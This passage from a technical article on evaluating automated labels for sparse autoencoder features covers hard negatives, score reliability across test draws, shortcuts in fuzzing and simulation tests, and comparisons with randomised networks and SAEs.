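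A detection test might combine the 20 activating texts with 100 random ones, one of which contains "stop". A careful scorer accepts all 20 activating texts and rejects 99 of the random ones, so the balanced accuracy is (20/20 + 99/100) / 2 = 0.995. If the negatives are instead the 80 texts that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature, the scorer accepts all of them, and the balanced accuracy is (20/20 + 0/80) / 2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. In general, the balanced accuracy is 1 − h/2, where h is the share of negatives that contain "stop".

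The choice of negative examples can reverse the ranking of two labels. Suppose 12 of the 20 activating texts contain "don't" and eight contain "won't".

| Label | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy, random negatives | Balanced accuracy, all negatives contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'stop'" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.5 |
| "'stop' after 'don't'" | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

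With random negatives, the label that is far too broad scores higher than the one that is a little too narrow. An explainer trained on these scores would learn to write broad labels.

Simulation has the same weakness in a milder form. Suppose for simplicity that every text has 32 tokens and at most one "stop", and that the feature's activation is either 1 or 0. The scorer predicts 1 for every "stop" and 0 for every other token. If the test consists of the 20 activating texts and 20 random texts without "stop", the predictions match the activations exactly and the correlation r is 1. If it consists of all 100 texts with "stop", the feature activates on 20 of the 3,200 tokens, but the scorer predicts 1 for 100 tokens, and r is 0.44.

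For rare features, this result is close to the square root of precision times recall, here √(0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.45. Taking the square root raises the score of a label whose precision or recall is very low. A score of 0.44 would also look respectable, since the median simulation score with Llama as the scorer was only 0.29. EleutherAI calls simulation biased towards recall because a scorer can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

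The other scores don't solve the problem. Fuzzing with misplaced marks gives the broad label a perfect score, because the scorer only has to tell a marked "stop" from other marked words. It would make a mistake only if it saw a marked "stop" in a text such as "the bus stop was empty". Surprisal and embedding scores also need negatives that contain "stop", because the label is about equally helpful for any text with the word. On Anthropic's scale, the label would get a 3 for every activating text.

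Purity does not catch the error, although Puri and colleagues designed it to show whether strong activations are exclusive to a concept. A broad label still scores high because every text that activates the feature does contain "stop". With the 20 activating texts and the 100 random ones, purity is 0.96. Puri and colleagues report a real case of this kind, in which a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" had the label "belt". Its purity was high, and the error became clear when new texts written from the label did not activate the feature.

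Purity is better at finding the opposite error, a label that leaves out part of what activates a feature. Puri and colleagues found another feature whose label described the main concept correctly but whose purity was low, because the feature also responded strongly to unrelated things.

### Finding hard negatives

Hard negatives for "stop" were easy to find because a program can search for the word. Random sampling would find them slowly. Most SAE features fire on less than 0.1% of a corpus, so 100 random texts will usually have nothing to do with the label. Paulo and colleagues note that one can't tell from such texts whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context, and that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

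If the label describes a subject or a style, researchers can use an embedding model to find the texts in a corpus that are closest to the label or to the activating contexts, then keep those on which the feature stays at zero. EleutherAI suggested this kind of search in 2024 but had not tried it. It also considered having a language model write the counterexamples, but found that models are not good at consistently writing text that almost contains a concept.

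The other method uses the SAE itself to find hard negatives. Large SAEs often divide one subject among several features, and the decoder columns of these features tend to point in similar directions. Researchers look up the features whose columns are most similar to that of the feature being labelled, and collect texts on which one of them fires but the labelled feature does not. For the "stop" feature, a similar feature might fire on bus stops. Bricken and colleagues' second Arabic-script feature fired on the prefix that the first one missed, so it would supply negatives for the first that the label "Arabic text" could not rule out. EleutherAI also tried this method but put the results in an appendix, because it had not properly dealt with similar features that fire on the same text.

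The two searches find somewhat different texts. Text similar to the label will often fit it, so it tests precision directly. Text from a neighbouring feature is similar in the model's internal representations but may not fit the label, in which case the scorer can easily reject it.

Delisle and Tan report results with both random and hard negatives in their 2026 study of massive activations. For each feature, they used up to 50 activating examples, 50 random examples on which it did not fire, and up to 50 hard negatives, on which it did not fire but a feature with a similar decoder column did. Each example was one token and up to 32 tokens before it. Qwen2.5 32B wrote the labels, and Mistral Small judged from each label whether the feature would fire. The table gives the average AUROC for 100 randomly chosen features per model.

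| Model | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

Scores fell for all eight models in the study, from an average of 0.79 to 0.68. Relative to the chance level of 0.5, the labels lost about two fifths of their apparent predictive power. Many labels evidently described the general area in which a feature fires but not what distinguishes the feature from its neighbours.

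Hard negatives also removed most of the differences between models. With random negatives, Gemma's features looked noticeably easier to label than GPT-2's, but with hard negatives they looked equally easy. When the language models swapped roles, so that Mistral wrote the labels and Qwen judged them, the average fell slightly to 0.76 on random negatives but was again 0.68 on hard negatives.

A label that scores low on hard negatives can still be useful. If one text in 100 contains "stop", a person searching 10,000 texts for this feature's activations can use the broad label to narrow them down to 100, of which 20 are correct, compared with one in 500 among all the texts. Hard negatives measure what the label still gets wrong after this first selection. Researchers choose them to be difficult, so the score also depends on how similar they are to the activating texts. An AUROC of 0.68 is meaningful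 only in comparison with other scores from the same kind of negatives.

### Which scores to use

Embedding or detection with random negatives is good enough for a first pass over a large SAE. Both need little compute and will identify labels that are mostly unrelated to their features. Paulo and colleagues recommend using embedding to find the worst labels, which researchers can then rewrite. But a low embedding score may only mean that the label is about grammar, as with the "plus" feature, so it makes sense to rescore low-scoring labels with fuzzing before discarding them.

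Fuzzing is the better choice for checking whether a label identifies the right words, for instance before comparing two features that fire in the same sentences. Simulation takes several times as much compute and mainly adds information about how strongly a feature activates. This can be worthwhile for a small number of features, such as those that need an alarm threshold.

A feature used as an alarm needs two further checks. The first is what a text contains when the feature fires, which matters to people reading the alerts. Purity and Anthropic's ratings measure this. The second is whether the feature fires whenever the labelled concept is present, which matters to people who rely on its silence. Among the prediction scores, only detection or fuzzing with hard negatives provides much evidence about this. For both checks, reporting the errors on activating and non-activating texts separately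 is better, because a balanced accuracy of 0.8 could come from a label that is too narrow or too broad.

No single score covers all of this, and a high score can be misleading. Puri and colleagues examined published labels for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer whose training had favoured labels with high simulation scores. They compared the 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores to a random selection. The top 10% did only slightly better on two of their other measures, and worse on purity. Huang and colleagues likewise found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident labels for GPT-2.

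A label should have at least one score for tokens and one for whole texts, such as fuzzing and detection, which together cost about $1,300 per 100,000 features with Llama. The linking-verbs label would have passed if fuzzing were the only test. The "stop" label would pass both tests if all the negatives were random, so at least one test should include hard negatives. If an explainer or an agent has used a score to choose between its own drafts, that score will be too high for the final label, which needs a different one. All of these scores measure correlation on the test texts. OpenAI warned from the start that even a high-scoring label might do very badly on other kinds of text. Effects on the model's output need a separate measure, such as the intervention score that Paulo and colleagues propose.

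## How the construction of the test moves the score

A label's score also depends on the test's corpus, the texts sampled from it and, for fuzzing, the tokens marked. The score is informative only if rebuilding the test would give roughly the same result and the scorer has to read the label to achieve that score. Two studies from 2026 raise doubts about whether these conditions hold.

### The same features, tested again

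Van der Ben and colleagues rebuilt the test many times. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, and four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. In each experiment they took up to about 270 features and changed one thing:

- the corpus: the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw: five random samples of ten texts from each feature's 100 strongest contexts
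- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording: the original label or one of three paraphrases

They also scored features from three SAE designs while keeping everything else the same. Researchers often use label scores to argue that one design produces more interpretable features than another. That argument holds only if the difference in scores between designs is larger than the variation caused by the test itself.

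Scores differed much less between SAE designs. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounts for 59% of the variance in scores and SAE design for less than 7% according to the main text, but a table in the appendix gives 50% and 2%. For detection, the corpus was the largest source of variance on both models. The highest share for SAE design in the table is 15%, for detection on Apertus. The shares in the table add up to about 100% without counting differences between individual features, so they apparently cover only the variance from the test and the design.

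On Pythia, the three designs had average simulation scores between 0.60 and 0.76. For a single SAE, the average ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 depending on the draw, so a researcher who tested two designs on different draws could have found either one to be better.

Ordinary error bars would not have revealed the problem. With 239 features per draw, the usual 95% margin for the average is less than 0.05, a small fraction of the gap between the lowest and highest draws. This margin assumes that chance affects each feature separately, but here whole draws shifted together. The shifts were also nearly the same on both models:

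| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Two unrelated models are unlikely to produce this pattern by chance, so the procedure is probably the cause. Each draw may have taken the same ranks from every feature's list, such as the 3rd, 17th and 40th strongest contexts. If so, sampling separately for each feature would average out much of this variation.

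### How well the scores agree

To measure whether individual features keep their scores, van der Ben and colleagues use the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the features' underlying scores, and σ²_within is the variance of a single feature's score from one test to the next. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. The researchers count that as good and anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the ICC for Pythia first and Apertus second.

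| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection was the steadiest score overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Paraphrasing a label made little difference to the simulation and detection scores, which suggests the scorer responds to the meaning of a label more than its exact words. But no score reached 0.5 when the corpus or the draw changed.

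A share of variance can't be below zero, so the negative values need explaining. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) write in *Intraclass correlation* that a negative ICC is a bad estimate, which can occur by chance. They also warn that the version of the ICC used here for draws is misleading if whole sets of measurements shift together, as these draws did. They recommend also computing a consistency version, which leaves out the shared shift. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the consistency ICC for simulation is about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The shared shift therefore explains the negative values, but individual features still changed rank almost at random between draws.

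The lists of best features confirm this. Two random lists of ten out of 239 features share 0.4 features on average. The top tens for simulation from two different draws shared slightly fewer than that on Pythia and about that many on Apertus. Choosing features for steering by their simulation scores from a single draw is therefore almost the same as choosing at random. For detection, the overlap was twice the chance level on Pythia and at chance on Apertus. When only the wording of the labels changed, about nine of the top ten features for detection stayed the same.

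In three of the five draws, the explainer gave one Pythia feature the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". Its detection score was 0.65 each time, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. This variation must come from the test texts or the scorer's answers, so better labels would not remove it.

Some of the instability may be specific to this study. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a prediction for every token, but in their published prompt they request one number per text. A correlation over a few texts would vary a lot by chance. Their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, so close to the chance level of 0.5 that there was little difference between features to measure. Paulo and colleagues' version of fuzzing worked much better, with a median score of about 0.76, and may also be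 more reliable.

Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, so they did not measure the effect of changing it. *C²R* (2026), a paper about a new way of training SAEs, compares scores by GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 for 128 features per SAE and reports correlations between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the training method. The choice of scorer seems to matter much less than the draw, although two models from the same company may share weaknesses.

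### When a different corpus should give a different score

The effect of a particular draw on the score is noise because the draw is arbitrary, but a feature can really behave differently in different corpora. One Pythia feature responded to bacteria and infections in the Pile and to computer viruses in GitHub code. The explainer wrote a suitable label for each corpus, and the simulation scores were similar, at 0.87 and 0.79. Another feature's label changed from descriptions of products and services in the Pile to "Disclosures, revelations, or directives" in Wikipedia, and its score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. This feature may have a clearer role in the Pile than in Wikipedia.

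Real differences between corpora are unlikely to explain all of the disagreement. Van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, both of which are largely general web text. To separate real differences from sampling variation, a researcher can take two samples from each corpus. If a feature's score changes as much between two samples of the Pile as between the Pile and Wikipedia, the comparison gives no evidence of a real difference.

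Averages over different corpora also cover partly different sets of features. Of 258 Pythia features that fired in at least one of the four corpora, only 190 fired in all four.

### Marks that reveal the answer

A score can also be perfectly repeatable but carry little information about the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) tested how well simple rules could score without using the label or the text. The main data were fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small. In each of 1,001 runs, a language model had judged about 20 activating and five non-activating examples. Nearly all the judgements came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B.

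Fuzzing needs marked tokens in both activating and non-activating examples, and the software chooses them differently. In an activating example, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest activation in that example. A non-activating example has no activations to go by, so the software marks a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens. That number is the average count of tokens with activation above zero per activating example, rounded up.

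This number is usually too high, because many tokens are active without reaching the 30% threshold. Suppose three tokens in an activating example have activations of 10, 2 and 1, and the rest are at zero. The threshold is 3, so the software marks only the first token. But it counts three active tokens, and if the other activating examples are similar, it puts three marks on every non-activating example. The correct answer is then yes for examples with one mark and no for those with three. In the stored runs, non-activating examples had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

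Chen's rule answers no if an example has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to non-activating examples, and yes otherwise. Its balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The rule is wrong only when an activating example has that same number of marks, as 613 of about 10,000 did in 500 of the runs. It was therefore right on about 94% of activating examples and all non-activating ones, which averages to 0.97.

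Neuronpedia stores the language models' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. The same code reproduced the order of the examples in all 2,030 stored runs that Chen checked, which makes the reconstruction credible.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the rule needs the number of marks on non-activating examples. The software calculates this number from the feature's real activations, which a scorer isn't given. Chen therefore looked for rules that don't need it. One is to answer yes if an example has fewer marks than the most heavily marked example in the run. It scored 0.905, but Chen had chosen it after looking at the data, so Chen fixed the rule and then tested it on 500 other features of the same SAE. There it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

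An even simpler rule is to answer yes if all the marks in an example are next to each other. Strong activations often fall on a single word or phrase, while random marks tend to be scattered. This rule scored 0.913 on the new features, and a scorer could apply it after seeing just one example.

The evidence for other models is weaker. Chen found only 27 stored runs for Gemma 2 2B, covering 12 features. On these, the rule with the extra information scored 0.981, against 0.794 for the language models. Of the two rules without that information, the adjacency rule scored 0.730 and the other scored 0.837. The other rule's lead over the language models could easily be due to chance.

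The newer version of EleutherAI's software has a similar flaw. Chen built 32-token examples with a copy of the software's procedure. Every non-activating example had a mark at the same position, compared with 4.3% of the activating ones. A rule based only on this position scored 0.978. Detection avoids this problem because its examples have no marks.

### Whether the language models used the marks

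Counting marks is a possible shortcut in this test, but the language models don't seem to have used it. If they had, they should have rejected activating examples with as many marks as the non-activating ones, yet they accepted these about as often as other activating examples. Gemini may have relied on the position of the marks, however. The stored examples are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is usually on the ninth. When the ninth token had no mark, Gemini accepted an activating example 24 percentage points less often. For Llama the difference was about four points, which could be chance. Examples without a mark there may be harder to judge, but if that fully explained Gemini's result, Llama should have had more trouble with them too.

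A more direct test is to remove the clue. Chen gave each non-activating example the marks of an activating example of the same length. A rule that looks only at marks can't do better than

balanced accuracy = (1 + D) / 2

where D is the largest difference between how often activating and non-activating examples have marks of any particular kind. In the stored runs, a number of marks different from the fixed one occurred in about 94% of activating examples and in no non-activating ones, which gives 0.97. With matched marks, D is zero and every such rule is reduced to guessing. Chen's counting rule fell to 0.499.

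Llama scored 0.861 with the original marks in Chen's own run and 0.001 lower with the matched ones, so it had apparently not been relying on the marks. Google had withdrawn Gemini 2.0 Flash by then, and its replacement in the test, Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.028 higher with matched marks. In earlier tests by Paulo and colleagues, a random label scored only 0.51 on fuzzing. This also suggests that language models don't simply exploit the marks, because a scorer that ignored labels and counted marks should have done better.

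The shortcut therefore makes a high fuzzing score hard to interpret on its own, but the score isn't necessarily wrong. Chen also did not find that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. When Chen rescored two SAEs of different sizes for Gemma 2 9B with Llama, matching the marks changed the gap between their scores by only 0.004. But this is weak support for the published ranking, because Llama had not reproduced the published gap even with the original marks.

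A scorer trained on such data is more likely to learn the shortcuts. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature in Neuronpedia's stored snippets. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.526 with the real activations when it was trained with labels, and still reached 0.438 when it was trained without them.

### Position, length and order

Simulation tests also have shortcuts. In Neuronpedia's examples for GPT-2 Small, 91% of activating snippets have their strongest activation on the middle token. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for every other token gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations, far above the typical simulation score.

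To remove this clue, Chen cut new windows of 64 tokens from web text, with the strongest activation at a random position. The middle-token rule then scored 0.003. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. On these windows, it reached an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones, which belong to other features. The real label did better for 46 of 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B scored lower, with 0.194 for real labels and 0.019 for shuffled ones. These results are good evidence that a scorer can use a label to predict activations.

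Jev had scored 0.478 on the stored snippets. A further experiment suggested that the drop came from the length of the text rather than the missing position clue. Chen cut the same occurrences into windows of 17 or 64 tokens, with the strongest activation either in the middle or at a random position. The short windows raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring the windows on the strongest activation lowered it by 0.006. Researchers who use windows of different lengths may therefore get different scores for equally good labels.

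Chen also tested whether the position clue changes the ranking of features. Jev's scores on the snippets and on the natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.732, and the test found no sign that the clue caused the differences. But when Chen added an artificial position clue to real text, scores rose and the ranking barely changed, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a clue that does change the ranking.

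The mixture of strong and random texts can raise a simulation score as well. A scorer that recognises the subject of a text can predict high values for the whole text without knowing which words matter. Chen separates this contribution from the rest:

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

In this formula, r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' real and predicted averages. η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. For Jev on the natural windows, the part from within texts was 0.285 and the part from between texts was 0.045, so most of its score came from picking out the right tokens.

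OpenAI's original test sets are less favourable. For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, predicting the text's true average activation for every token would have scored 0.288, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. Recognising the right kind of text is a legitimate use of a label, but an overall score of 0.160 is too low to show that GPT-4 also found the right words.

### Running a more reliable test

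The cheapest improvement is to repeat the test on several draws and report how much the scores vary. Averaging also makes the scores of individual features more reliable. By a standard formula, the average of k draws has a reliability of

k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC)

Detection on Pythia has an ICC of 0.18, so 14 draws would be enough to reach 0.75. On Apertus, where the ICC is 0.07, it would take about 40. Repeating the test is affordable for comparisons between SAEs, which usually rely on a few hundred features. Scoring 250 features 14 times would cost about $21 at the price that Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection with Llama 3.1 70B. Doing the same for 100,000 features would cost more than $8,000, so it makes sense to screen them on one draw and repeat the test only for those that somebody wants to use.

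Van der Ben and colleagues suggest two minimum standards for such repeated tests. The ICC should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between lists of top features should be at least twice what chance would produce. They also warn against checking only whether the labels stay similar, since similar labels can have very different scores.

Shuffling the labels tests whether the scorer uses them at all. The researcher gives each feature another feature's label and runs the same test again, which doubles the amount of scoring. If the shuffled labels score well above chance, the scorer is getting some of its answers from something other than the labels. But even a label that is far too broad, such as "the word 'stop'" in the earlier example, would easily outscore a shuffled label about banking. A stricter control would use the label of a similar feature, such as one for bus stops.

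Researchers should also report the score of the best rule that ignores the label alongside every scorer's result. Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if the scorer beats this rule with the real label but not with a shuffled one. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores don't meet this standard because the counting rule beats them. The labels may still be good, so it makes sense to repair the test. Chen recommends giving non-activating examples the same pattern of marks as activating ones and cutting windows at random positions.

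The input should begin with the special start-of-text marker when the model computes activations. When Chen recomputed activations on the stored snippets, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.08 without the marker and 0.98 with it.

Published scores are comparable only if readers can see how the researchers obtained them. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist covering the corpus, sampling, number of draws, explainer and stability. The table adds details that Chen's results show are important.

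| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and type of text, and the number of features that did not fire |
| Windows | Length, position of the strongest activation, and use of the start marker |
| Activating texts | Number and selection method, such as ten at random from the top 100 |
| Non-activating texts | Random texts or hard negatives, and the method of placing marks |
| Draws | Number of draws and variation between them |
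| Models | Names and versions of the explainer and scorer, and the share of unusable answers |
| Software | Version and settings |
| Stability | ICC, overlap between top features, or both |
| Baselines | Scores for shuffled labels and for the best rule that ignores the label |

Some of these details are easy to overlook. In Chen's tests, the software could not read the format of a quarter of Gemma 3 27B's replies, which left only 386 of 500 features for the comparison. In the current version of EleutherAI's software, the setting "center_examples" centres the examples when it is switched off. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) lists ten forms of the ICC that can lead to different interpretations, so researchers should also name the exact form they used.

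## What random networks and random directions score

A label can predict a feature's activations well without describing anything the model learned in training. To check for this, researchers label and score features that can't reflect learning, such as those of a network with random weights. If these labels score as well as labels for a trained network, a high score isn't evidence that training produced the labelled concept. Shuffling the labels can't replace this check, because it only tests whether the scorer uses them.

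*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls a positive result on such a network a "dead salmon", after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. That mistake is easy to fix, but it is harder to deal with AI results that are well above chance and still no better than those from a randomised network.

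### Random directions in a trained network

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single units in image networks, then did the same for random directions in the same layers. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for another shared a round stroke at the top. AlexNet, a larger network for photographs, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents.

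Their evidence was a few rows of images for each network, with no measurement. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measured the difference between units and random directions. It applied a random rotation to AlexNet's activations, which replaces each unit with a random combination of units but loses no information. Interpretability fell significantly, so the units matched concepts better than random directions, even though the top images for both could look meaningful.

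In both studies, as with BERT's random directions, the network had been trained. Training affects which images lie close together, so even a random direction could pick up something learned. Random directions therefore test whether a particular unit is special, but researchers need a random network to test whether training matters at all.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues used this stronger control for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared several versions of the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) that differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the model.

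| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own values before training | Pythia's own values before training |
| Re-randomised | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

The re-randomised weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace. The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the model had dimensions, kept only the 32 strongest activations at each token, and were trained on 100 million tokens of web text. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

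For the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest models. Detection, which uses no marks, gave similar results, so the flaw in fuzzing that Chen found can't be the whole explanation. The pattern also held with ten times as much training data and with different numbers of features.

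Heap and colleagues also trained very small SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many features as dimensions and four active at a time. These reconstructed the model's activations clearly worse, but their labels scored about the same.

### Why words survive random layers

The scores seem to depend more on consistent token vectors than on trained weights. The labels fail in the noise control, where the weights are trained but a token never has the same vector twice. They do well in the randomised versions, which have untrained weights but always give a token the same vector.

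Random layers can preserve this consistency. Suppose a vector x is the product of a matrix D and a long list z that is mostly zeros and records, for example, which token is present. The columns of D are the directions that represent the entries of z. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so an SAE may still be able to find it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, and small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure can survive these too. Random networks may also create some of the structure. When the researchers passed unstructured noise through a small random network, SAEs could represent the output almost as sparsely as when the input was structured. The researchers leave open whether preserving structure or creating it matters more in language models.

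A feature in a random network could therefore fire on every "Monday" and nowhere else. The label "the token 'Monday'" would be exactly right and pass a test with any choice of negatives. But it would not be evidence that the network had learned anything, because "Monday" was already a separate token before the network processed any text.

A feature for all seven days would be more informative. With random embeddings, "Monday" is no more similar to "Tuesday" than to "carrot", so an SAE would be unlikely to group the days together. With trained embeddings and random layers, the group could still appear, because training tends to give related words similar vectors. The days-of-the-week feature in GPT-2 Small is computed directly from the embeddings, so its grouping may well be learned, but not by the layers above them.

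Labels can make these simple features look like abstract concepts that the network has learned. Heap and colleagues print nine randomly chosen features from the randomised models, and each fires on a single token in the contexts shown. One fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label describes nouns for people or things that possess or have authority over something. Another fires on "Christian" in Hans Christian Andersen's name and in a remark about Christian leaders, and its label mentions religion and technology.

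### How abstract the features are

To look for a difference that the label scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the share of the feature's total activation in its top contexts that falls on token v. The entropy is 0 for a feature that fires only on "Monday" and log 7, or about 1.95, for one that fires equally on the names of the seven days.

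In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not rise across layers. But high entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract, since the noise control had consistently high entropy and its features made no sense.

The trained and randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B differed most clearly when the researchers compared label scores with entropy, which measures how varied the tokens that activate a feature are. In the randomised versions, features that fired on more kinds of token generally had lower label scores. Only the trained version also had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well.

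An average score can hide complex features that have good labels. Suppose 90 of 100 features in a random network fire on single tokens and score 0.9, and the other ten score 0.5. The average is 0.86. If a trained network has 50 single-token features that score 0.9 and 50 complex ones that score 0.82, its average is also 0.86, even though it has a much larger number of complex features with good labels.

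Entropy is a crude measure of abstractness. A feature that fires on "the" only in text about machine learning would have an entropy of zero, even though it depends on the subject of the passage. A feature that fires on "stop", "Stop" and "STOP" would have a higher entropy, even though it only ignores differences in capitalization.

The first version of the paper had a bolder title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and some interpretability researchers thought readers were making too much of it. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributed the similar scores to single-token features, which are the easiest to label. Another blamed the evaluation method and predicted that features from random networks would prove much worse on closer inspection.

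In 2023, Bricken and colleagues examined the features of a one-layer model with random weights. Many features fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. Their label scores separated the trained model from the random one. This fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap between trained and random models is wider when the models are small, so a reassuring result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

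### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their main experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and SAEs with 73,728 features. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** The decoder columns are random and never change. Training adjusts the encoder.
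- **Soft-frozen decoder:** The columns start out random and can move a limited distance. Their cosine similarity with their starting directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, has to stay at 0.8 or above. After each training step, the software pulls back any column that has moved too far.
- **Frozen encoder:** The encoder rows are random and never change, so each feature looks for a random pattern. Training adjusts only the decoder and the thresholds for firing.

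They report that the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For this test, GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features per SAE and used each label to sort 50 activating texts from 50 random ones. In sparse probing, which tests how well a single feature can identify a concept such as the sentiment or language of a text, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. In causal editing, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72. This test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

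The baseline figure for each test is the best result from any baseline, so the figures don't all come from the same one. The table gives averages over three runs for one type of SAE, BatchTopK. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
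| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across three layers in two language models, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, so saying that the baselines match them is a little too strong. Many of the gaps are small, though. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the probing scores partly reflect the size of the SAE, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

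The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because its columns can move a long way towards true features. A column that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any starting direction, so the columns can't line up closely with true features. A stricter limit of 0.95 leaves room for only about 0.31, and causal editing still scored 0.68, which is better evidence for their argument.

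The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for labels, because training can still freely adjust when each feature fires in the other two. Only about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7, so label scores did detect random activation patterns, at least on average. Still, those features got fairly good labels for patterns the SAE was not trained to find. Labels from the soft-frozen and frozen-encoder baselines included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which is much more abstract than a single token. This is probably because Gemma itself was trained, so a random direction can pick up concepts that Gemma has learned.

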